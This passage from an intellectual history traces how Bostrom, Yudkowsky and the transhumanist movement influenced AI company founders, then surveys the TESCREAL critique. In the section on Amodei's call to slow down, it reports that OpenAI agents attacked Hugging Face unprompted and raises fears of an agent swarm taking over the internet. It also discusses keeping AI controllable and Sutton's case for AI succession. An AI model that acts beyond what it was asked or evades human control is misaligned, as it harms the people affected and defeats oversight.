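For the Institute, the best-documented cause is Yudkowsky's change of mind about how a superintelligence would choose its goals, which Timelines dates to between 2000 and 2003. The evidence includes his later recollections and the texts he published before and after the change, which differ in the way his account implies. His change of mind does not explain why Bostrom included a badly programmed superintelligence in his list. Bostrom thanked Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Institute, for comments on the 2002 paper, and Bill Joy for discussions. These acknowledgments are good evidence that he had heard the worries of singularitarians and of a leading critic, but not of what he took from either.

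Bostrom used the size of the hoped-for future as a premise, so it clearly affected how much weight he gave to safety. He reasoned that if people alive today have no chance of a vast future and possible people do not count, preventing extinction is one great cause among several. Once that future is included, preventing extinction becomes a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four".

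Hope alone did not make people cautious, however. The Extropians of the early 1990s expected unlimited lives and expansion through the universe, and Yudkowsky in 1996 expected minds beyond his understanding. They all wanted to reach these futures quickly because they did not yet think that getting there was likely to kill them. Yudkowsky's later fear that a machine would kill six billion people was sufficient reason for caution, even without a picture of 10³⁸ happy minds.

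Bostrom and Yudkowsky's hopes for the future explain their response to the danger better than their fears do. Joy also thought that the new technologies could destroy humanity, and he wanted people to give them up. Bostrom and Yudkowsky could not accept that as a permanent answer, because it would have meant giving up the future they wanted. They looked for a way to build a superintelligence that would not kill everyone, and in 2013 the Institute still listed building one as something it might have to do.

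## The early visions in the AI companies, 2010–2026

By 2013 the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, thought that others might build the first superintelligence. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had already set out to do so when they started DeepMind in London in 2010. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others followed with OpenAI in 2015, and Dario Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021.

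These founders had many connections with the early movement, but some are much better evidence of influence than others. When someone who builds AI names an earlier writer as an influence, that is stronger evidence than records that people met, worked together or invested money. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, since two people can take the same idea from a third. For example, the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* includes a 2007 talk by the forecaster Paul Saffo called "Machines of Loving Grace", the title Amodei later chose for an essay on the benefits of AI. Amodei's first footnote links to a poem by Richard Brautigan, which is almost certainly where Saffo found the phrase too.

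### DeepMind and Peter Thiel

Hassabis, a former chess prodigy turned neuroscientist, spoke at the 2010 Summit about what AI researchers could learn from the brain. He said that the brain replays experiences during sleep to derive general principles, and that machines should do something similar. *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine history of the company, describes the talk as a pretext for meeting Peter Thiel, who funded the conference. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted one minute with Thiel. His opening slide showed DeepMind's name in public for the first time.

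Hassabis had prepared for the meeting by finding out that Thiel loved chess. According to Business Insider, relaying a *New York Times* report, he talked to Thiel about how the bishop and the knight have the same value but different strengths. Thiel agreed to see him, Legg and Suleyman the next day, and later invested about $2.25 million, DeepMind's first significant funding. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who spoke at the 2011 Summit, also invested. He said in a comment preserved at *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he had joined only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

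The contact is well documented, but it is weak evidence of what Hassabis believed. He seems to have used the Summit mainly to reach an investor. Legg had a longer history with these circles. He had worked for Ben Goertzel's company Webmind around 2000, and Goertzel credits him with suggesting the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, ended by discussing the dangers of superintelligent machines.

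In June 2026 Hassabis recalled the business plan he had shown investors: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else" (McDowell, 2026). The plan resembles I. J. Good's idea of a last invention, but without Good's condition that the machine be docile.

### OpenAI and the benefit of all humanity

OpenAI's founders acknowledged their reading more openly. In August 2014 Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Early in 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. Thiel and other donors pledged a total of a billion dollars when OpenAI opened that December.

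In February 2023 Altman also credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing on Twitter that he had interested many in Altman's circle in AGI, had helped DeepMind get its funding, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was partly teasing, because he was thanking Yudkowsky for speeding up work that Yudkowsky thought might kill everyone. Still, he was acknowledging a debt, and the tweet is consistent with what he wrote in 2015, before he had any reason to tease.

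In its 2015 founding statement, OpenAI set the goal of advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit "humanity as a whole", unconstrained by a need to make a profit. Yudkowsky had also wanted a superintelligence to serve everyone, but he imagined a single AI that would act only where people's deeper wishes agreed. OpenAI wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and that as many people as possible should have it. This vision is closer to Max More's idea of individuals changing themselves, or to Bostrom's principle of wide access.

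In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It would try to build such systems itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if it helped others build them. If a careful project with similar values came close to succeeding first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start assisting it. MIRI had likewise written in 2013 that it would build a superintelligence only if necessary.

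The phrase "benefiting all humanity" is too common to prove that it came from any particular thinker. The Outer Space Treaty used similar words in 1967. What Altman and Musk read is better evidence of influence, and they mainly took from it the danger of superintelligence and the idea that its benefits should go to everybody. Neither document mentions longer lives, altered bodies or posthumans. OpenAI kept the goal of benefiting everybody even after it compromised its freedom from profit by setting up a profit-making arm in 2019.

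### Amodei's compressed century

Anthropic's links with the early movement are partly financial, since Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), which Amodei co-wrote, credited MIRI with studying some of the same problems at a more philosophical level. Amodei's hopes for the future are harder to trace to the movement than this work on risk.

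Amodei set out those hopes in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He defined powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for weeks and to run as millions of copies, each working perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asked what it could achieve in five to ten years.

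Amodei did not think AI would transform the world in days. More intelligence helps only until something else becomes the bottleneck, and he named five such constraints: the speed of the physical world, missing data, unpredictable chaotic systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. For example, cells take time to grow however clever the biologist is. Anna Salamon had argued in 2009 that an intelligence explosion might be sudden. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei's constraints apply more to medicine than to software.

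His central estimate was that AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He thought that roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that the rate might be ten times as high with many more talented researchers. CRISPR was his best example, because scientists had known of the bacterial system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. He doubted that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

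| Field | Forecast for the first 5–10 years | Evidence Amodei gives |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | Prevention and treatment of nearly all natural ones | The record of vaccines, especially mRNA vaccines |
| Cancer | Cases and deaths down by 95 per cent or more | Death rates have fallen about 2 per cent a year for decades |
| Lifespan | About 150 years | Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century; some drugs lengthen rats' maximum lifespan by 25–50 per cent |
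| Mental illness | Cures for most of it | The same faster discovery, applied to the brain |
| Poor countries | Growth of 20 per cent a year, as a "dream scenario" | East Asian economies grew by about 10 per cent a year |

Some of these trends fall short of the forecasts. If cancer deaths keep falling by 2 per cent a year, they will be 64 per cent lower after 50 years and 87 per cent lower after 100, so a 95 per cent fall would require a faster decline. An African economy with $2,000 a head that grew by 20 per cent a year would have about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Amodei hoped it might reach China's present level in five to ten years, but at this rate it would take all ten to come close.

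Of the forecasts that extrapolate from a trend, the one about lifespan is the weakest. As Amodei acknowledged, life expectancy rose in the twentieth century mostly because fewer children died. Medicine could prevent every death before the age of 80 and still leave life expectancy far below 150. To reach 150, researchers would have to slow ageing itself, and a drug that works in rats is only a modest start.

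### The parts Amodei would rather not call science fiction

Amodei gave several reasons for having said little about such benefits before. He thought companies that praised AI sounded like propagandists, and he disliked leaders who talked as if they were prophets "leading their people to salvation". He also thought people often discussed radical futures in a "sci-fi" tone, with uploaded minds and space travel, which made those futures look like a fantasy for a narrow subculture.

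Amodei objected to the tone more than to the forecasts. He thought uploading was almost certainly possible in principle, but left it out because it probably would not happen within ten years. He wrote that once people live to 150, medicine might reach "escape velocity", adding years to life faster than they pass. Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing who spoke at the 2009 Summit, had popularised that term. Amodei also promised "biological freedom", in which everyone could choose their appearance, their weight and "what they want to become". More and Anders Sandberg had called nearly the same thing morphological freedom, and it covers the fifth of More's amendments to the human constitution. Amodei expected people to spend more of their lives in moments of love, beauty or creative inspiration, the same experiences that Bostrom's imaginary posthuman had appealed to.

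Amodei names none of these people. The term "escape velocity" very likely came to him, directly or indirectly, from life-extension campaigners. The other similarities might have arisen separately, since anyone who asks what medicine could do without limits will think of longer lives and better moods. He did cite Scott Alexander, a blogger who became known through LessWrong, for the view that competition eventually tends to produce compassionate and cooperative societies. This is an acknowledged connection with Yudkowsky's community, but Amodei cited Alexander for agreeing with him and did not say he got the idea there.

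Amodei and Yudkowsky read the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's novels, quite differently. Yudkowsky saw it as a warning about people who no longer matter to their own story. Amodei praised its values as a "winning strategy", because fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy are hard to argue against and tend to reinforce one another. He didn't think people needed to be the best at something for it to be worth doing, and gave his own video games and bicycle rides as examples. These are convincing for hobbies but less so for the researcher who wanted patients to need him. Amodei admitted he had no clear answers about meaning or how people would earn a living.

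Amodei also considered people who refuse the new technologies. He feared that those least able to make good decisions might reject the tools that would improve their judgement, and might end up as an underclass. He would not force them to accept the technologies, but hoped that most would change their minds. Unlike Bernal, who imagined a human zoo, Amodei regarded such a split as a failure to be prevented. However, treating refusal as a sign of poor judgement does not account for people who think carefully about a treatment and still decline it.

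The essay is humanist by the usual definition. Amodei judges AI by what it does for human health, freedom and prosperity, and he thinks simple moral intuitions lead towards democracy and "Enlightenment values". He hopes that liberal democracy will triumph, as Francis Fukuyama dreamed, and that people will also have the longer lives and altered bodies that Fukuyama called a danger to liberal democracy.

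In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of AI, Amodei (2026) explained that he had wanted to give people something inspiring to fight for, which he thought both accelerationists and AI safety advocates had "oddly" failed to do. This criticism is unfair to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who had each spent years describing futures worth reaching, but it is a reasonable complaint about how little of that work the public had seen.

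### Altman's gentle singularity

Altman used the old vocabulary much more freely in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), which begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In Vernor Vinge's sense of the term, nobody can see past an event horizon, but Altman predicted that in the 2030s people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes, while intelligence and energy became wildly abundant.

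Altman used Kurzweil's picture of exponential growth to explain how rapid progress could feel gradual. The curve looks vertical to someone looking ahead and flat to someone looking back, and each wonder becomes routine before the next arrives. He suggested that robots might build more robots, that data centres might build other data centres, and that AI might do ten years of research in a year or a month. He called present AI tools a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He also expected "the merge" to happen slowly, with some people choosing to connect their brains to computers and many others living much as before.

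In his 2017 blog post "The Merge", Altman thought that humans would either design a successful merger with machines or serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one and is then no longer needed. His 2025 essay treated merging as a personal choice, but gave no reason to think that people who declined would keep any influence.

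The first of the two steps in Altman's plan is to solve the alignment problem by making AI systems act on "what we collectively really want over the long-term". His example of failure is a social media feed that keeps people scrolling when, on reflection, they would prefer to stop. Yudkowsky had drawn the same distinction in 2004, between a decision and a volition. Altman had read Yudkowsky and was quite likely influenced by him, but he cited nobody here, so the influence is unconfirmed.

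Yudkowsky spent most of his paper on the difficult problems of how to combine conflicting wishes, when to leave a question alone and whom to count. Altman did not resolve them and left it to the world to start a conversation about "how we define collective alignment". This is more democratic than Yudkowsky's scheme, in which the AI would not have shown people its reasoning, but a company already building the system needs an answer before the conversation ends.

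The second step is to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country controls too much of it. Altman trusted society to make mistakes, learn from them and adapt. This is More's argument for many small experiments. It fails when a mistake is fatal, which is presumably why Altman put alignment first.

Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summarised the thesis of Altman's essay as "AI is all upside". Altman did mention unsolved safety problems and the loss of whole classes of jobs, though he dealt with the job losses in a sentence before turning to how much richer the world would be. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the more serious complaint that Altman was trying to convince people that everything would be fine when by default it would not. Altman's evidence is that people adapted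 easily to the AI of 2020 to 2025, but nobody who feared superintelligence had claimed that those systems would be hard to live with.

The word is still in use despite its long association with science fiction. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that comments by Altman and Musk had drawn new attention to it.

### What Suleyman means by humanist

Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who met Thiel in 2010, now runs Microsoft's AI business. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), he announced a new team and defined its goal as very advanced AI that always works in service of "people and humanity more generally". He credited humanism with fighting off orthodoxy, totalitarianism and pessimism, and preserving dignity and the freedom to reason.

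Suleyman's definition consists mostly of exclusions. He did not want an "unbounded and unlimited entity" with a high degree of autonomy, and he rejected a race to AGI. Humans were to stay "at the top of the food chain", with AI as a controllable subordinate. He put avoiding harm before acceleration. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Suleyman would give up some capability to keep control, and quoted him calling acceleration at all costs a "crazy suicide mission".

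Suleyman proposed three uses for Microsoft's humanist superintelligence: a personal AI companion for everyone who wants one, expert medical diagnosis, and plentiful clean energy, which he expected before 2040. He wrote of human flourishing and improvement but proposed no changes to the body or the lifespan, so his humanism is closer to the education and public services in Huxley's 1957 essay than to anything More or Bostrom wanted. He took the word "superintelligence" and part of his fear of the technology from the early movement, but rejected or ignored most of its other ideas.

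He hoped to reduce the danger by building separate systems for particular fields. His main example was a medical program that solved 85 per cent of the difficult diagnostic cases published by *The New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 20 per cent for doctors. The doctors worked without colleagues or reference books, so the comparison favours the program. The program is also a poor example of a specialised system, because it got that result by using o3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. If the best medical systems turn out to be general models applied to medicine, limiting them to medical work will not remove their other abilities.

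Suleyman admitted that he had met nobody with a reassuring answer to the larger problem of how people could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter. Yet he also promised an AI that "can't open a Pandora's Box". He was describing what he would like to build, and nobody has yet shown how to build it.

The timing also had a business reason. Fortune (2025) reported that an agreement with OpenAI had barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train. Suleyman announced his team after those limits ended. A distinctive message helps a new competitor, but this one also commits Microsoft to restraint that its rivals have not promised.

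Suleyman breaks most sharply with the transhumanists when he states that "humans matter more than AI". The 1998 drafts of the Transhumanist Declaration had included artificial minds among those whose well-being counted. In a LessWrong discussion with the same title as his essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, one reader worried that Suleyman would conclude that people could have no ethical concerns at all about how they treat digital minds. He had not quite said that, since one can put humans first and still think it wrong to make a conscious machine suffer.

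### MacAskill and the narrow target

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, thinks most such visions aim too low. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from August 2025, he separates the chance that humanity survives from how good the future will be if it does. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 100, we have an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and a typical future if we survive is worth 10. The expected value is 8. Making survival certain would raise it to 10, a gain of 2. Making the future as good as possible, with the chance of survival still at 80 per cent, would raise it to 80, a gain of 72, which is 36 times as large.

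The figures are only illustrations, and the result depends heavily on valuing a typical surviving future at 10. If it were worth 70, perfecting it would gain 24 and securing survival would gain 14. MacAskill uses a low figure because he thinks a future can go wrong in many independent ways, and the losses multiply. A rich, free and peaceful society might still mistreat digital minds, as ours mistreats farmed animals, or waste nearly all the resources it could reach in space. If five such problems each halve the value, about 3 per cent is left.

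This extends Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile to cases where no single badly programmed mind controls everything. It also challenges Bostrom's Maxipok rule, which treats all acceptable futures alike. Bostrom's influence on MacAskill is clear, since MacAskill spent years at Oxford among Bostrom's colleagues and discusses his work directly.

Amodei found his good world almost "overdetermined", as if many different attempts to imagine one would lead to roughly the same place. MacAskill, by contrast, thinks a future of abundance and freedom, which he calls a common-sense utopia, could still lose most of the available value through a moral mistake that nobody notices. Amodei can point to the spread of democracy and human rights as evidence of convergence. But he also lists the world wars and recent authoritarian successes as reversals, and moral progress so far has mostly helped groups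 that could eventually demand it, which farmed animals cannot do and digital minds might be trained never to do.

MacAskill advises keeping options open, preventing any small group from seizing power through AI, and deciding early what rights digital minds should have. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* is about what people would do afterward if all this went well.

### The successors and the accelerationists

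Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, rejects the assumption that humans must stay in charge. In his 2023 talk "AI Succession", he argued that people should prepare for machines to succeed them and not resist. He quoted Hans Moravec's advice to give our "mind children" every advantage and bow out when we can no longer contribute.

Sutton has since set out the argument in four steps:

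1. Humanity has no single government or shared view that could control what everyone does.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.

He concludes that succession by AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. He considers it a great transition for the universe, from things that replicate to things that intelligent beings design, and thinks people can choose to see the machines as offspring and be proud of them.

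The first three steps are plausible, although treaties have sometimes restrained governments that shared very little. The fourth is less certain, since the cleverest people seldom run the world, but an intelligence gap as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees might well be decisive. Even if all four hold, they show only that succession will happen. Pride also requires judging that the successors are good, just as parents who are proud of a child usually have some reason to think the child won't kill them. Choosing to see the successors as good does not make them so.

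Larry Page, the Google co-founder whose company bought DeepMind in 2014, held a similar view. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard Page and Musk argue at a party, reported that Page considered digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and accused Musk of being "speciesist". Musk has said this disagreement was one of his reasons for starting OpenAI. If so, the old dispute over Moravec's hopes and human survival helped create OpenAI, although Musk has also been in litigation with it and has reason to stress his original motives.

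Accelerationists want to reach advanced AI as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who at first wrote under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. He and his allies argue that the universe favours systems that capture more energy and use it to grow, and that intelligence and markets are the best means of doing so. In their founding notes, they said they had no particular allegiance to biological life, which they said distinguished them from transhumanists.

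Verdon's chip company is called Extropic, a word the Extropians made familiar, so he probably knew of them. His liking for free markets and expansion through space fits the 1996 Principles. But More meant extropy as a metaphor, whereas Verdon bases his case on actual thermodynamics. He therefore faces a larger version of the difficulty More had in defending self-transformation as natural, because cancer also captures energy and grows, and the laws of physics are no reason to help it.

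The investor Marc Andreessen wrote accelerationism's best-known text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He named Kurzweil, the economist David Friedman and John Galt, the hero of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, among his "patron saints". More had recommended Friedman's and Rand's books to Extropians in 1998. Andreessen did not list More, so this shows only that they drew on some of the same authors. Andreessen also wrote that if slowing AI down leads to deaths it could have prevented, those deaths are a form of murder. Bostrom had made a similar argument for speed, citing the people who die each day, but he ranked safety higher.

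### Amodei's call to slow down

Few people had promised more from AI, or sooner, than Amodei, which on these lines would have made him an accelerationist, but he had also long worried about risk. In 2026 his emphasis shifted toward that worry. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Amodei wanted governments to act faster, and by September he also wanted AI development to slow down.

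In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) first said he still believed that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. His father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he knew the harm a delay can do. He then gave two reasons to slow down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up AI development, at Anthropic and elsewhere. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet.

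He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then try to coordinate worldwide. Training would continue, but developers would have to take enough time to make each model safe. He thought that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, because present models are capable enough to show researchers what goes wrong. Yudkowsky would dispute the last point, since he argued in 2022 that lessons from weaker systems may fail on the first system able to kill everyone. By 2025 he was calling for an international halt.

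The call to slow down is consistent with the main argument of the hopeful essay, in which Amodei described the risks as the only thing standing between humanity and a good future. Waiting would also do less harm than it sounds. A rough estimate from Bostrom's figures is that each percentage point cut from the risk of extinction justifies about thirteen months' delay, so a two-year delay would be justified for people alive today if it cut the risk by about two points.

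Two parts of the earlier essay fit less well with Amodei's later views. In a footnote, he had written that he expected AI's ability to improve AI to matter less than readers might imagine, because other bottlenecks would limit its effect on science. Those bottlenecks may still prevent sudden change in biology, but they do not protect people from software that improves faster than anyone can check it. He had also wanted democracies to gain a clear lead by "scaling quickly" and keeping chips from their adversaries. He still wanted democracies to keep that lead, but now he also hoped for safety agreements with those adversaries.

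According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support for a slowdown, while President Trump refused and the Chinese leadership saw a "Cold War playbook". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He objected to letting the industry regulate itself. This objection concerns who should enforce a slowdown and does not weaken the case for one.

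On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denied that building AI was like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the odds depend on what builders and governments do. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he now called self-regulation insufficient. He wanted regulators to be able to block the training or use of dangerous models, and proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors. He also wanted to hold back models that passed certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety, but did not specify the levels.

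Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes the CEO's view that a complete pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first and because the benefits of AI were great. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, replied that the law should ban any AI too powerful for humans to control. He and Senator Bernie Sanders were sponsoring a bill to do so.

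In December, Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opens his essays with AI's great potential and asserts without argument that it will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is fair about superintelligence. Amodei's reasons for expecting cures are detailed enough to check, but his confidence that careful work can make the risks "very small" is based mostly on experience with weaker systems. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which is about a ninth of the shorter delay Amodei had asked the whole industry to consider.

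## What historians and critics say of the visions

Amodei, Andreessen and Sutton disagree about how fast to build advanced AI and whether people should stay in charge of it. Several critics focus more on the hopes such people share, tracing these hopes to eugenics, Christianity or capitalism, or objecting that most of them will never come true.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, made the most widely discussed of these arguments in their 2024 paper "The TESCREAL Bundle". Torres had coined the acronym from the initials of seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here mainly means Ben Goertzel's version, in which people merge with technology and eventually learn to engineer space and time. The rationalists are the community around LessWrong. Longtermists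 hold that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres compared the seven movements to suburbs that have grown together until nobody can see the borders. Each movement grew out of earlier ones, and many of the same people shaped several of them. Torres argued that they also share a vision of abundance, immortality and trillions of posthumans among the stars, and that this vision is a central reason companies are trying to build AGI.

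According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, Gebru and Torres drew on texts by leading figures, journalists' investigations of who funded whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They concluded that the seven TESCREAL movements have common origins, expect either utopia or apocalypse, display discriminatory attitudes, and have great influence among technology billionaires.

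The label caught on quickly. Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile for a while, and Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025) relied on Torres to explain what such people believe.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on the history of eugenics. Engineers can test a medical scanner because they know what it is for. Nobody can list everything people might do with a general AI, so nobody can design tests to show that it is safe. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems with defined tasks. Yudkowsky, whom Torres counts as a TESCREAList, also thinks companies should stop developing general AI, though he fears extinction more than the present harms to workers and users that Gebru and Torres describe.

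### Shared people and shared beliefs

Torres defines a TESCREAList as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". This definition is broad, because a link can be a belief, a job or an investment. Jaan Tallinn, for example, invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic, but this does not show that the companies' founders agree with him or with each other.

Brennan argues in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Torres confuses what people believe with the assumptions behind their debates. Republicans and Democrats disagree about most things, but a medieval peasant would notice that both want elections and equal laws. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that intelligent life should spread across the stars. Yet Yudkowsky concludes that AI research should stop, while Andreessen concludes that delaying it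 kills people. Brennan thinks an outsider can use the acronym to follow such a debate, but not to learn what any one person thinks. For example, many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

Gebru's research institute, DAIR, quotes Torres on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as saying that effective altruists and accelerationists have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". The two groups share some hopes, such as expansion into space, but their visions differ on whether humanity should survive. Verdon and his allies have no particular allegiance to biological life, whereas Bostrom wrote that human beings are not disposable.

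James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh attacked the acronym TESCREAL from the left in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They argued that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore, and that condemning them all discourages people from thinking about the future when they most need to. They were still arguing for a left-wing futurism in 2025, on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

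Hughes is good evidence for the first point, since he spent years trying to turn transhumanists into social democrats. The word "conspiracy" is less fair, because the friendships, mailing lists and donations that Gebru and Torres describe were mostly public. A secret plot isn't needed to explain why people who read the same books came to similar conclusions.

In the interview *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Sirius, a longtime associate of the transhumanists, asked Torres how many people accept the whole bundle. Answering that would take a survey, because a list of famous people with two or more links cannot show what other people believe. Torres has nevertheless made the claim stronger over time. Torres's summary in *TESCREAL*, a later reference article, refers to a single "TESCREAL movement" and adds nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism to its roots.

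### The claimed descent from eugenics

Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. In the first, which began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, eugenicists tried to control who had children. In the second, which began in the 1990s, they hoped to use genetic engineering to change people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in the second wave and argue that it kept many of the first wave's attitudes.

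Several forerunners were eugenicists, including Julian Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. His influence on the Extropians is less certain, since Max More says they coined "transhumanism" independently. Even direct influence would not show that the later movement shared the forerunners' views on eugenics, just as Haldane's socialism does not show that More is a socialist.

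Much also depends on what counts as eugenics. Torres calls transhumanism "liberal eugenics", in which parents, not the state, make the choices. In *Apology for an Old Email* (January 2023), Bostrom denied supporting eugenics "as the term is commonly understood" but favoured wide parental choice, including some enhancements. He has rejected coercive eugenics since the 1990s. If the term covers any selection of embryos, however, he supports some eugenics, as do the British and American clinics that already screen embryos for disease.

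Bell and Taillandier point out that Bostrom thought a libertarian approach, which would leave decisions to parents, was less appropriate to reproduction than to other matters. He wanted governments to subsidise enhancements considered beneficial and outlaw harmful ones. Officials would then have to decide which traits are beneficial, a judgement that earlier eugenicists made with far too much confidence.

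Torres also quotes a passage from Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk, in which he considered whether less intelligent people might have more children until humanity became "less brainy but more fertile". Early eugenicists commonly had this fear, so the passage is fair evidence that Bostrom took one of their worries seriously. But Torres does not quote what follows, where Bostrom noted that IQ scores had risen sharply over the past century and that natural evolution was probably too slow for the danger to matter.

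### Bostrom's email of 1996

The most damaging document is an email Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, when he was a student in London. In a discussion of offensive ways of communicating, he wrote in crude terms that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom, Oxford Philosopher, Admits Writing Racist N-Word Email* reports that he said he believed this. He then used a racial slur to describe how most people would hear the sentence. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father of Longtermism’ Sent Very Racist Email* quotes him conceding that he might be "wrong about the facts" and reports that he thought it laudable to get people used to offensive truths.

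Bostrom republished the email in January 2023 because he had heard that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing material. He called it disgusting, wrote that it did not represent his views "then or now", and said that he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He blamed unequal education, nutrition and health care for some differences in cognitive ability. He did not say whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, writing that it was not his field and that he would leave the question to others.

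Some effective altruists found the apology inadequate. *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, a post sharing it on their forum, says that it read like damage control and that Bostrom might still hold the old view to some degree. The University of Oxford, where he worked, condemned the email "in the strongest terms possible", as EdCentral reported, and investigated. In August 2023 the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

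The email shows that Bostrom, one of the movement's most important thinkers, made a racist claim as a young man and expected to be able to say such things on the list. It supports what Gebru and Torres say about discriminatory attitudes. His apology only partly weakens that support, because he rejected the slur much more clearly than the claim about intelligence. But one man's email does not show what the other subscribers thought, and his arguments for longer lives and wide access do not rely on any claim about race.

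Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres also cite other offensive statements, support for the political scientist Charles Murray, and a general preoccupation with IQ. The preoccupation with IQ is the hardest of these to assess. People can want everyone to become cleverer without thinking that clever people matter more, and Bostrom argued explicitly that clever people do not. But a community that constantly ranks minds by intelligence may find it easier to rank people's worth too.

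### Whether the vision drives the race to build AGI

Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits but thinks this is only part of the explanation. The evidence includes statements by powerful people. Musk shared a paper by Bostrom with the comment "Likely the most important paper ever written", and said William MacAskill's book on longtermism closely matched his own philosophy. Altman wrote that "galaxies are indeed at risk".

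These remarks and the founders' reading help explain why anyone started DeepMind and OpenAI when most researchers thought AGI was far off. They explain less about the race since then. An investor who expects AI to do most office work has sufficient reason to fund it, even with no interest in posthumans. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views. If the present founders all lost interest in the distant future, their competitors would probably carry on.

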